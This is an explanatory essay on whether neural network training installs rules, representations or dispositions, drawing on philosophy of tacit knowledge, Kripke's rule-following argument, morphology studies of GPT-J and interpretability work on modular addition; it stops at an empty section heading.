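# What training installs in a neural network: rules, representations or dispositions

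## What does training change in a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Engineers start with random values, and an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The trained network can translate, write code or answer questions, but the engineers have no account of what it has learned. Some researchers describe what it has learned as a set of rules, others as representations of whatever the inputs are about, and others as only tendencies to respond in certain ways.

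Training changes a network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), a survey for philosophers, describes a network as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on its connections, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The values that the units compute for a particular input are called activations. They vary with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next.

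### One step of training

The last layer of a language model gives each possible next token a score. An operation called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Now suppose that the training text continues with C. The loss is the number that measures the error, and for language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct token, here 2.41. Training needs to know how the loss would respond to a small rise in each score, and the list of those rates is the gradient. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the standard result for this loss: the gradient on the scores is the list of probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct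 token and 0 for the rest. That gives 0.665, 0.245 and −0.910. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size, from the current values. With a step size of 1, applied directly to the scores:

| Token | Score | Probability | Gradient | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.452 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.755 | 0.253 |
| C (correct) | 0 | 0.090 | −0.910 | 0.910 | 0.295 |

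The probability of C has more than tripled, and the loss has dropped to 1.22. The gradient for C's score is as large as the error in its probability, so if that probability had started at 0.99, the gradient would have been −0.01 and the step would have changed almost nothing. B's probability rose a little even though its score fell, because A's score fell further.

Real training has to change the weights, because the network computes the scores afresh from each text and nobody can set them directly. The training procedure works backwards from the scores to find how each weight contributed, then adjusts the weights. The same weights produce the scores for every other input, so correcting the predictions on one sentence also changes the predictions on others.

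Ren gives an approximate formula for how much learning one example changes the network's log-probabilities on another input. It multiplies the error on the learned example by a measure of how similarly the two inputs' scores depend on the weights, and by a factor that rescales the result according to what the network already predicts. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, Ren took one deliberately oversized step on an image of a "4". This raised the probability of "4" both for that image and for a similar-looking image of a "9", while the predictions for a "0" hardly moved. The formula drops terms that are negligible for one small step, but Ren acknowledges that they can matter over a long training run.

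Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, extend the analysis to individual tokens in language models. Learning one token in its context raises the probability of another when their gradients point in similar directions, and lowers it when they point in opposing directions. On this account, forgetting is this lowering of probability. It can happen abruptly, from a few updates on which the model was confidently wrong, or gradually, from many weak conflicts that add up. Two texts don't need to share words for this influence to occur. The researchers used their formula to match English exam questions with the same questions in Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. With a small model, the success rate was 0.488 when they counted only the direct overlap between predicted tokens, and 0.625 when they added the influence that passes through the shared output layer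 and the layers below it.

### From the training objective to the trained system

Developers train a chatbot by repeating such steps in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a body of text that often contains trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. The second stage, fine-tuning, can use examples or rewards. With examples, developers write or select good responses to prompts, and the network learns to predict them with the same loss as before. With rewards, the model produces responses, something scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a survey by Millière and Buckner, explains the classic version, in which people rank alternative responses, a second network learns to predict their rankings,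 and its scores serve as the reward. Developers now also let a model act over many steps in a software environment and reward the outcome of the whole episode. Reward training also works by changing weights, but whether it gives the model a goal is contested.

Millière and Buckner argue that the objective used to train a network does not completely describe what the network does. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a network trained to predict the next token does nothing else, so describing it in terms of rules or reasoning adds nothing. This inference also ignores fine-tuning, which optimises the model for something besides predicting text. Their 2024 version compared the argument to denying that a piano can produce harmony because it is only hammers and strings.

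Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that calling a language model a next-token predictor leaves some of its abilities unexplained. They imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict next tokens, but that doesn't explain why the baseball system can list the pitchers of no-hitters in the 1970s but is poor at explaining how to whisk an egg. Their second argument is about function. Fine-tuning adapts a language model to new uses, just as Play-Doh's makers adapted a wallpaper cleaner into a toy. This argument doesn't apply to a base model, which nobody has adapted to a new use. The baseball example doesn't depend on fine-tuning, since a difference in the training text would be enough to produce it.

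Exposing the fallacy removes an argument that networks *cannot* contain rules or representations, but it is not evidence that they do. Similarly, a developer who rewards honest answers cannot conclude from the reward alone that the network is now honest. The gradient in the worked example contained only the gap between the probabilities and the correct token. Any arrangement of weights that closes this gap achieves the same loss, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out which arrangement training produced.

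### Three descriptions of one behaviour

Linguists test a model's grammar with sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet". The next verb must be plural to agree with "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Suppose a model reliably gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

A **rule** is a general instruction that covers an open-ended set of cases. For this behaviour, the rule would be to give the verb the number of the main noun in its subject. To claim that a network has this rule is to claim that it has it tacitly, meaning that the causal structure that produces its verbs mirrors the rule, even though the rule isn't written out in the weights. Philosophers disagree about what would establish that. The network might instead use a heuristic, a shortcut that works for a limited class of inputs, such as "agree with the nearest noun". Both the rule and this heuristic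 give "are" after "The keys", but after "The keys to the cabinet" the rule gives "are" and the heuristic gives "is". Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models were trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb, which fit the heuristic as well as the rule. The models still made the verb agree with its subject when many words separated the two, as the rule requires.

A **representation** is an internal state that carries information about something, affects later processing because it carries that information, and can be wrong. Here it would be a pattern of activations that differs between singular and plural subjects and determines the choice of verb. If the pattern for plural subjects appeared after "The key to the cabinets" and the model continued with "are", the network's misrepresentation of the subject as plural would explain the error. How much evidence is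 needed to establish a representation is again disputed, but a pattern that accompanies plural subjects without affecting the verb would not qualify.

A **disposition** is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Here it is the tendency to favour "are" over "is" after openings like "The keys to the cabinet".

The rule and the representation are proposed explanations of the disposition. They are compatible, since a network might conform to the agreement rule by using a representation of grammatical number.

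### Thin and thick dispositions

In a thin sense, it is trivially true that training installs dispositions. A network would produce some set of output probabilities for any input, and each pairing of an input with its probabilities is a disposition. A network with random weights has as many of these as a trained one, so training only exchanges one set for another. The philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine from 1981 that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, has them too. Having thin dispositions therefore doesn't distinguish a trained network from a random one or a lookup table. The dispute is over whether rules or representations explain a network's thin dispositions, and whether any of them are also dispositions in a thicker sense, meaning that they are stable across wordings, formats and settings and so help predict what the model will do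 in untested situations. Human habits, which form through repetition and are triggered by cues, are dispositions in this thicker sense.

Anyone looking for thick dispositions has to separate them from abilities. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, define an ability as what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, and a disposition as what it does when its abilities are intact. In the thin sense an ability is also a disposition, so the contrast applies only to the thick sense. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call dispositions propensities and give the example of a system that prefers red and must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a faint preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue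 pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A system that can tell 100 from 101 and still takes the red pot chooses wrongly because of its preference, not because it lacks an ability.

The example also shows why abilities and propensities need different mathematical models, since too much caution can ruin a bet just as too little can. The usual model of an ability gives the chance of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's level, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that success is near certain in the middle of a band from l to u and becomes less likely on both sides.

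A lasting change also differs from one that the prompt produces. A model's reply depends on its weights, the text it is given (the context), and a random draw among the tokens that the weights and context make possible. The context alone can change behaviour a great deal. If a prompt contains a few English sentences with their French translations and then a new English sentence, the model will usually translate the new one, although no weight has changed. Schulz and Scheuber propose testing whether a change is lasting by opening a new conversation with nothing carried over. If the change disappears, it was in the context; otherwise it is in the weights. The new conversation must also exclude any memory file that the system wrote for itself, because that counts as context.

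They apply the test to an experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its answers moved from the range for little or no anxiety to the range for high anxiety when they followed a story about, for example, a car accident. A new conversation would erase the effect. When other researchers fine-tuned models on flawed computer code, the altered behaviour persisted in new conversations because the change was in the weights. In the thin sense, the accident story changed no disposition, because GPT-4 was already disposed to give anxious answers after such a story, and the story supplied the condition.

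*EigenBench* (2025) tried to measure directly how much thick disposition remains when the context varies. It combined five language models with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate), each set by an instruction before the prompt, and scored the values that each of the 25 combinations displayed. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for 21%. The paper interprets the 21% as evidence of dispositions that persist across prompts. That seems fair, but the proportions depend on the personas. Four of the five specified a definite outlook, and with milder instructions the model would presumably have accounted for more of the variance.

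Questionnaires are a poor guide to a model's dispositions. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined dozens of models with self-reports and decision tasks, and reached the conclusion stated in its title. Part of the problem is that a model may favour one end of an answer scale whatever the question, and a careless scorer will mistake this for a trait. The tendency could well be a stable disposition, but not the one the questionnaire is meant to measure. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) adds that a model may not behave in line with the traits it reports, and therefore turns questionnaire statements into scenarios with a choice between two actions.

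The best evidence for thick dispositions would be successful prediction, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have had some success with it. They pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other of traits such as risk aversion, estimated the strength of the tendency on one set of tasks, and predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Propensity and ability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. But because the researchers induced the tendencies themselves, the result is stronger evidence that a tendency can carry over from task to task than that ordinary training produces such tendencies.

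## When does a network have a rule, and not just conform to one?

A model that reliably continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" conforms to the rule of subject-verb agreement, but so would a model that had memorised the right verb for every subject it was likely to be given. The philosopher W. V. Quine, in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), distinguished fitting a rule from being guided by it. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule accurately describes it. A rule guides behaviour only if the person also knows the rule and can state it. A foreign learner who recites "plural subject, plural verb" before choosing "are" is guided by the rule, whereas the behaviour of many native speakers only fits it.

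Quine was criticising linguists who followed Noam Chomsky in claiming that speakers unconsciously know a grammar. Two different grammars can produce the same sentences, so a speaker's behaviour can fit both. Quine asked what evidence could show which one was the speaker's real grammar if the speaker could state neither. The same problem arises for a network, and Quine's test for guidance doesn't solve it. A chatbot can state the agreement rule because its training text includes explanations of grammar, and it could do so even if the rule played no part in how it chooses verbs.

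### Evans's hundred sentences

In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), Gareth Evans answered Quine's question with a miniature language. It has ten names and ten predicates, and every sentence is a name followed by a predicate, such as "Ann sings", which makes 100 sentences. One theory of their meaning has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The axiom for "Ann sings" is that it is true if and only if Ann sings. Another theory has 21 axioms. Ten specify the person each name refers to, ten specify what each predicate applies to, and a combining axiom makes a sentence true if and only if its predicate applies to the person named. Both theories assign the same meanings to the 100 sentences, so anyone who understands the language fits both.

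The theories differ once they become claims about causes. On Evans's account, a speaker tacitly knows the axiom for "Ann" if a single state of the speaker explains how they understand all ten sentences containing "Ann". They need not be able to state the axiom, and no part of the brain need contain it in written form. A speaker who tacitly knew the 100-axiom theory would have 100 separate states instead. The two kinds of speaker should therefore lose and gain sentences in different patterns:

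| What happens | 100 sentence axioms | 20 word axioms and a combining axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Damage destroys the state for one axiom | One sentence lost | Ten sentences lost for a word axiom, all 100 for the combining axiom |
| The speaker learns the new name "Kim" from "Kim sings" | One sentence gained | Ten sentences gained |
| The speaker discovers from "Ann sings" that "Ann" names someone else | One sentence reinterpreted | Ten sentences reinterpreted |

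Martin Davies developed this into a general criterion for tacit knowledge in "Tacit Knowledge and Subdoxastic States" (1989). A theory derives the meaning of each sentence from particular axioms. Wherever the derivations of several sentences use the same axiom, the processes by which the system understands those sentences must share a causal factor. Davies called a process causally systematic when its causal structure mirrors the derivations in this way. A network would tacitly have the agreement rule if the same part of its processing determined the verb for all subjects, rather than one part for "keys" and another for "dogs".

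The patterns in the table are evidence of this structure, but they don't define it. If a brain happened to store ten sentence entries side by side, one injury could destroy all ten, which would look like the loss of a word axiom.

Evans described tacit knowledge as a set of dispositions, one for each word. Having such a disposition requires an underlying state that produces all of its responses. On this account, a tacit rule is a disposition whose responses share a cause. To find out whether training installed a rule, a researcher has to find out which of the network's responses have a common cause.

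### Distributed networks and look-up tables

Some networks clearly meet Davies's criterion. Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, applies it to psychologists' models of reading aloud, in which particular units stand for particular letters, sounds and words. Every word that contains a given letter activates the same unit, and that unit contributes to the pronunciation. These models therefore have spelling-to-sound rules in a weak sense, although they contain no explicit instructions.

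Most trained networks use distributed representations, in which an item is a pattern of activations over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Andrews discusses one such network, a reading model that Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published in 1989. Its pattern for a word doesn't divide into parts for the letters, and its pronunciation of any letter string depends on all the words in its training set. Andrews concludes that it doesn't contain rules in the sense that the older models do. Davies reached a similar conclusion in "Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks" (1990) ("connectionist" is the older word for neural network research). He accepted that a network could tacitly know rules, but thought that networks with distributed representations typically don't know the rules people use to describe the task, because no factor is common to all the cases. If such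 a network learned Evans's language, damage to one unit would probably make it slightly worse at many of the 100 sentences, which matches neither pattern in the table.

According to *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the standard connectionist view is that a theory made of rules describes an idealised part of what a network does but doesn't explain why the network does it. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" model that has two systems, or two aspects of a single system, one of which actually embodies the rules.

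Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had objected to neural networks as models of the mind because they lacked such structure. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by a "classical" architecture, in which thoughts are built from reusable symbols. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) summarises their 1988 challenge to connectionists as having to explain this systematicity without merely implementing a classical architecture. On this argument, a network without the structure would fail as a model of thought, and a network with it would only show how to build a symbol system out of units. The second possibility doesn't threaten the claim that training installs rules, and it would be remarkable if training produced a symbol system.

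Jürgen Schröder objected in 1998 that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. Neither has a common causal factor for each rule, but they seem very different. A table for Evans's language has one entry per sentence and none for a new one, while a network uses the same weights for every sentence and may handle new ones correctly. Schröder proposed revising the notion of causal systematicity, and linked his revision to the idea that several dispositions can have the same categorical base. A categorical base is the structure that underlies a disposition. The mobile electrons in a metal, for example, make it conduct both heat and electricity. Similarly, one set of weights could underlie a separate disposition for each rule without containing a separate part for each. Schröder accepted that such rules might be psychologically real even if no single rule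 had effects of its own.

This revision could easily count too many things as rules. All of a network's dispositions, including its memorised exceptions, have its weights as their base, so a shared base cannot distinguish a rule from a memorised list. It also matters whether the weights play the same role in each case the rule covers. This is a matter of degree, and researchers can investigate it through interventions (deliberate changes to weights or activations).

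### Kripke's argument

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea describes a basic deep network as one trained to exhibit a large set of input–output dispositions. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that dispositions cannot determine which rule someone is following. He imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Let "quus" be an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both plus and quus. The person now answers 125 to "68 + 57". Kripke asked what fact about them makes it true that they meant plus all along, so that 125 is correct and 5 is a mistake.

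Suppose developers train a network on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Addition fits these examples perfectly, but so does an operation that gives 5 whenever either number is above 99 and otherwise adds, so the loss is the same for both.

Networks don't always resolve such ambiguities the way people do. Marcus (2003) describes a task in which the inputs and outputs are strings of four binary digits. In every training example, the output is the same as the input, and the last digit is 0. When then shown 1111, people answer 1111, but some networks answer 1110, which is just as consistent with the examples. This happens because, in a simple network, the update to a weight is proportional to the activation passing through its connection. The input unit for the last digit is always 0 during training, so its outgoing weights are never adjusted, while the output unit for that digit learns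 to stay at 0.

A dispositionalist can reply that the network's dispositions determine which rule it has, even if the data don't. It already has dispositions for sums that nobody has tried, so an experimenter can enter "140 + 75" and see whether it favours 215 or 5. Kripke had two main objections to this reply.

His first objection was that dispositions are finite. Addition has an answer for every pair of numbers, but some numbers are too long for a person to take in within a lifetime, or for a network to process. The network's dispositions therefore fit both addition and any operation that differs from addition only on numbers the network cannot process.

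The second objection concerns errors. Suppose the network answers "58 + 67" with 115 because it fails to carry the 1. Its dispositions then fit an operation that is the same as addition except that 58 and 67 make 115. We can call the answer a mistake only if we have already decided that the network was adding. Kripke similarly argued that whether a machine's unexpected output is a malfunction depends on what its designer intended. The developers of this network did intend it to add, but that intention is a fact about them, not about the network's weights.

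In reply to the first objection, C. B. Martin and John Heil argued in "Rules and Powers" (1998) that a disposition isn't limited to the occasions on which it can show itself. A sugar lump is disposed to dissolve in countless cups of tea, though it will only ever dissolve in one. Jared Warren, in "Killing Kripkenstein's Monster" (2020), added that dispositions can be composite. Someone may be disposed to add two digits, to carry when the result exceeds 9, and to move one column to the left and repeat. Together these steps cover numbers of any length, although nobody could complete them for very long ones.

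In "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984), Simon Blackburn replied to the second objection by counting more dispositions as relevant. People are disposed to give wrong answers, but also to withdraw them after checking. The experimenter could likewise ask a language model to redo 58 + 67 column by column and see whether it replaces 115 with 125. Kripke had anticipated this reply and pointed out that some people persist in an error even after correction. Another option is to consider only what a system would do under ideal conditions, but this is circular if "ideal" means "conditions under which it adds correctly".

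For networks, I find the appeal to composite dispositions most useful, because it leads to something researchers can check. A network that had merely stored 10,000 answers would have no disposition to add a single column, whereas one that worked column by column would use the same mechanism for each. That mechanism would be the kind of common causal factor Davies required, and researchers have begun to look for it by tracing the circuits that perform arithmetic in trained networks. Finding one wouldn't completely answer Kripke, since the mechanism too would be finite and could fail. It also wouldn't answer his further complaint that a rule determines what someone *ought* to answer, which no description of what they will answer can do. But Evans and Davies define a tacit rule only in terms of what causes the answers.

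### The past-tense dispute

Psychologists first debated these questions using working networks in the study of word formation. In "On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs" (1986), David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that took the sound of a verb as input and produced the sound of its past tense. They gave it neither the rule "add -ed" nor a list of exceptions. They trained it first on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 others, most of them regular. Like many children, the network at first got irregular verbs right, then treated them as regular for a period, as in "comed", and later got them right again. Rumelhart and McClelland took this to show that a mechanism can produce lawful behaviour without explicitly representing the law.

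Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticised the model in "On Language and Connectionism" (1988). Bechtel (2002), in *Connectionism and the mind*, divides their objections into linguistic and behavioural ones. One linguistic objection is that "ring" and "wring" sound alike but have the past tenses "rang" and "wrung", so a network that receives only sounds cannot get both right. One behavioural objection is that the network produced bizarre past tenses for some unfamiliar regular verbs, such as "membled" for "mail". Pinker and Prince also argued that its childlike relapse came from the sudden expansion of its training set from ten verbs to 420. They defended a role for rules, and Pinker later developed a dual-mechanism theory in which a rule produces regular forms and an associative memory supplies irregular ones.

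The parallel dispute about reading aloud produced evidence resembling Evans's damage test. Andrews reports that patients with surface dyslexia can still read by rule but have lost much of their knowledge of particular words. Defenders of rules took this as proof that rules and knowledge of particular words are separate. Against them, David Plaut and McClelland built a network in 1993 that pronounced invented words well, which the 1989 network had not. They attributed this mostly to its architecture, but Andrews points out that they had also changed the input so that each unit stood for a particular letter or letter group in a particular position. With that change, the researchers may have supplied the common components themselves.

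### How a language model forms new nouns

Regular word forms are poor evidence in this dispute, because a system can produce them by rule or by analogy with similar words it has stored. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how adjectives become nouns with -ity or -ness, a process that is regular for some adjectives and variable for others. Adjectives ending in -able strongly favour -ity, as in "availability", and those ending in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in -ive or -ous can take either.

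The researchers studied GPT-J, a model with about six billion weights whose training text is public. They fitted two psychological models to the adjectives and nouns in that text. The rule model compares pairs of words, extracts rules of varying generality, and applies the most reliable one that matches a new adjective. The analogical model stores every pair instead of extracting rules. It compares the new adjective with all the stored pairs and chooses the ending whose examples have the greater total similarity to it. Each model had one version that counted each word once and another that counted every occurrence.

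Hofmann and colleagues then invented 50 adjectives for each ending, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that neither they nor their nouns occurred in the training text. For each one, they compared the probabilities that GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns, using 12 different prompts. The percentages show how often each psychological model made the same choice as GPT-J:

| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
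|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The invented adjective "pepulative" illustrates the difference. The rule model gives "pepulativity" because adjectives in -tive mostly take -ity. But one of the closest stored words is "manipulative", and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The analogical model that counts every occurrence therefore gives "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J.

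The paper's claim that analogy matches GPT-J much better on the variable endings seems too strong. The analogical model leads the better rule model by 4.6 percentage points for -ous and by 2.6 points for -ive, where the difference is not statistically significant. Even the best model disagrees with GPT-J on about three in ten of these adjectives, so GPT-J may be doing something that neither kind of model captures.

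A second experiment used real words to test whether GPT-J might still have rules for the regular endings. In the study's 2024 preprint, Hofmann and colleagues list the most likely candidates: use -ness after -ed, -ing, -ish and -less, and use -ity after -able, -al, -ar and -ic. They argue that if a rule generates these nouns afresh each time, how often a noun occurred in training shouldn't matter. They took nouns whose rival form never occurred and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred the real form. For all ten endings tested and every prompt, the preference was stronger for nouns with more than 100 occurrences than for those with ten or fewer. The effect was largest for the endings where -ity and -ness compete most. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule.

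The frequency effect is good evidence that GPT-J has stored many individual nouns, but it is evidence against a rule only if we assume that a system with a rule doesn't also store the rule's outputs. Someone who knows 12 × 12 by heart can still multiply, and will be more confident about 12 × 12 than about 17 × 23. Hofmann and colleagues mention that a model might memorise examples but generalise by rules. This would show up in the invented -ish words, but the two psychological models agree on those.

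The study also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. The analogical model that counted each word once best matched their majority choices, with 76% agreement for -ive and 64% for -ous. Agreement was 63.2% and 50.3% for GPT-J, and only 44% and 40% for GPT-4. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while how often each word occurs influences language models. The way models split words into tokens may contribute to the gap. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Unlike "Likely", "Unlike" is Unlikely*, found that this splitting makes it harder for models to form some new words with prefixes or suffixes, though less so for the largest models with enough training data.

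### A common cause for "a" and "an"

Comparing outputs cannot directly show whether many responses share a cause. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) intervened inside three small models to find out how the models choose between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the next word's sound, not its spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". Text doesn't contain sounds, so a model could only infer the relevant property from how words are used.

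They started with the embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens when it begins processing them. They trained a classifier to separate initial vowel sounds from initial consonant sounds, using only words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". The classifier used a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of the numbers. They tested it on the exceptions, where the first letter gives the wrong answer. It classified all 41 correctly for the first model, 39 of 41 for the second and 49 of 50 for the third.

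Next, Kim and Lee made 500 artificial tokens whose numbers statistically resembled those of real words. They varied only the amount of the vowel direction in each token, then put the token into a sentence for the model to translate from Chinese. As the amount increased, the models shifted from "a" to "an". This is Evans's learning test with an unfamiliar word, and the result is what he would expect from a shared state. The models couldn't have memorised an article for these tokens because the tokens weren't in their training data. The preference for "an" was weaker than the preference for "a", probably because "a" is much more common in English, so a shared cause evidently doesn't rule out the influence of frequency.

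A model has to produce "a" or "an" before it produces the next word. Kim and Lee found that its activations at that point predict the coming word. When they changed those activations along the direction corresponding to the vowel sound, the models switched articles in roughly 84% to 90% of cases at the most effective layer. They haven't traced the complete computation, and they explicitly decline to claim that the models apply a symbolic rule. But Davies's criterion requires a common causal factor, not a symbolic rule, and here a single direction affects the article before a wide range of words.

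The models could not report what they were using. When Kim and Lee asked them whether an artificial word began with a vowel sound, changing the same direction affected their answers only weakly and inconsistently. Evans expected tacit knowledge to be isolated in this way. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can use that belief to avoid the food, warn a friend or kill an enemy, but tacit knowledge of a language helps them only to use that language. The models merely fit the rule for "a" and "an" by Quine's standard, but they come close to knowing it tacitly by Evans's.

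## Have rules been found inside trained networks?

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a tacit rule, because researchers know the rule before they examine the network. They can check whether one part of the processing produces every sum, as Davies's criterion requires, or whether different parts handle different sums. The clearest case is a small network from 2023 that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Sums start again from 0 when they reach a fixed number p, the modulus. If p is 7, then 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 is 1 more than 7.

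### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used a modulus of 113, which gives 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, and it eventually got almost all the others right too. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine attention layers, which copy information from one token's position to another's, with feed-forward layers, whose units (neurons) process each position separately.

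Nanda and colleagues concluded that this network adds by rotation. Picture the numbers 0 to 6 spaced evenly around a clock face. To add 5 to 3, start at 3 and turn through the angle that belongs to 5. A point on a circle has a cosine and a sine as its coordinates, so a network can do the turning by multiplying and adding. With p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the steps are:

1. The embedding turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle, 2πa/7 or 2πb/7. The number 3 becomes (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 becomes (−0.223, −0.975).
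2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two points using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is (0.623, 0.782), which is where the number 1 sits on the circle.
3. The output weights compare this point with the position of every possible answer c. The score for c contains the term cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

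The number k is the frequency, and in the steps above it is 1. With k = 2, each number sits two places further round the circle than the one before it, so different numbers become neighbours. These are the terms for 3 + 5 at all three frequencies that p = 7 allows:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| **1 (correct)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
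| 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |

With p = 7 and only the frequency k = 1, the correct answer leads its neighbours by 0.377. With p = 113, the neighbours would score 0.998 against the correct answer's 1, and a tiny error in the computation could put one of them first. Adding frequencies solves this, because an answer that scores close to the correct one at one frequency scores much lower at another. The network used five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of their cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variance in its scores.

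A good fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons each closely followed a simple formula in one frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. They also identified ten directions in the neurons' activations that the output weights use, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than assigning every answer the same probability.

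This network meets Davies's criterion because each frequency's mechanism contributes to all 12,769 sums, including the 70% that the network never trained on. Its structure also roughly matches Evans's second theory. Each number has its own embedding, so damage to the embedding of 3 should affect only the sums that contain 3, while damage to the weights that combine the two points should affect every sum. Kripke's objection that dispositions are finite doesn't apply here, since modular addition has a finite number of cases and the network can process them all.

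### Memorising first

The network took time to learn this method. It soon answered all its training pairs correctly but still failed on most other pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed shift from memorising to generalising "grokking".

To see what was happening in the meantime, Nanda and colleagues tracked two quantities. One was the loss on the training pairs after they removed the five frequencies from the scores. A network that relies on memorised answers should hardly suffer from this, but one that relies on rotation should fail. The other was the loss when they kept only the five frequencies, which shows how well the rotation mechanism does by itself. The two measures divided training into three phases:

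- Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised. The five frequencies played no part in its answers.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation mechanism formed and gradually took over the training pairs. Accuracy on new pairs hardly changed.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs shot up.

For thousands of passes, the network contained much of the mechanism for adding but didn't yet have the disposition to add correctly, because the memorised answers interfered. Anyone who tested only its outputs at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had memorised a list of answers and hadn't learned a rule.

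Memorised answers and rotation fit the training pairs equally well, so the error on those pairs can't explain the change. Nanda and colleagues attribute it to weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Rotation gets the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks never generalised, so whether training installed a rule depended on details that have nothing to do with addition. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the network improved on training pairs and new pairs together.

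Chance also helps determine which frequencies a network uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training builds on structure that the random starting weights happen to contain. Two networks can therefore learn the same rule using different frequencies.

### Clocks and pizzas

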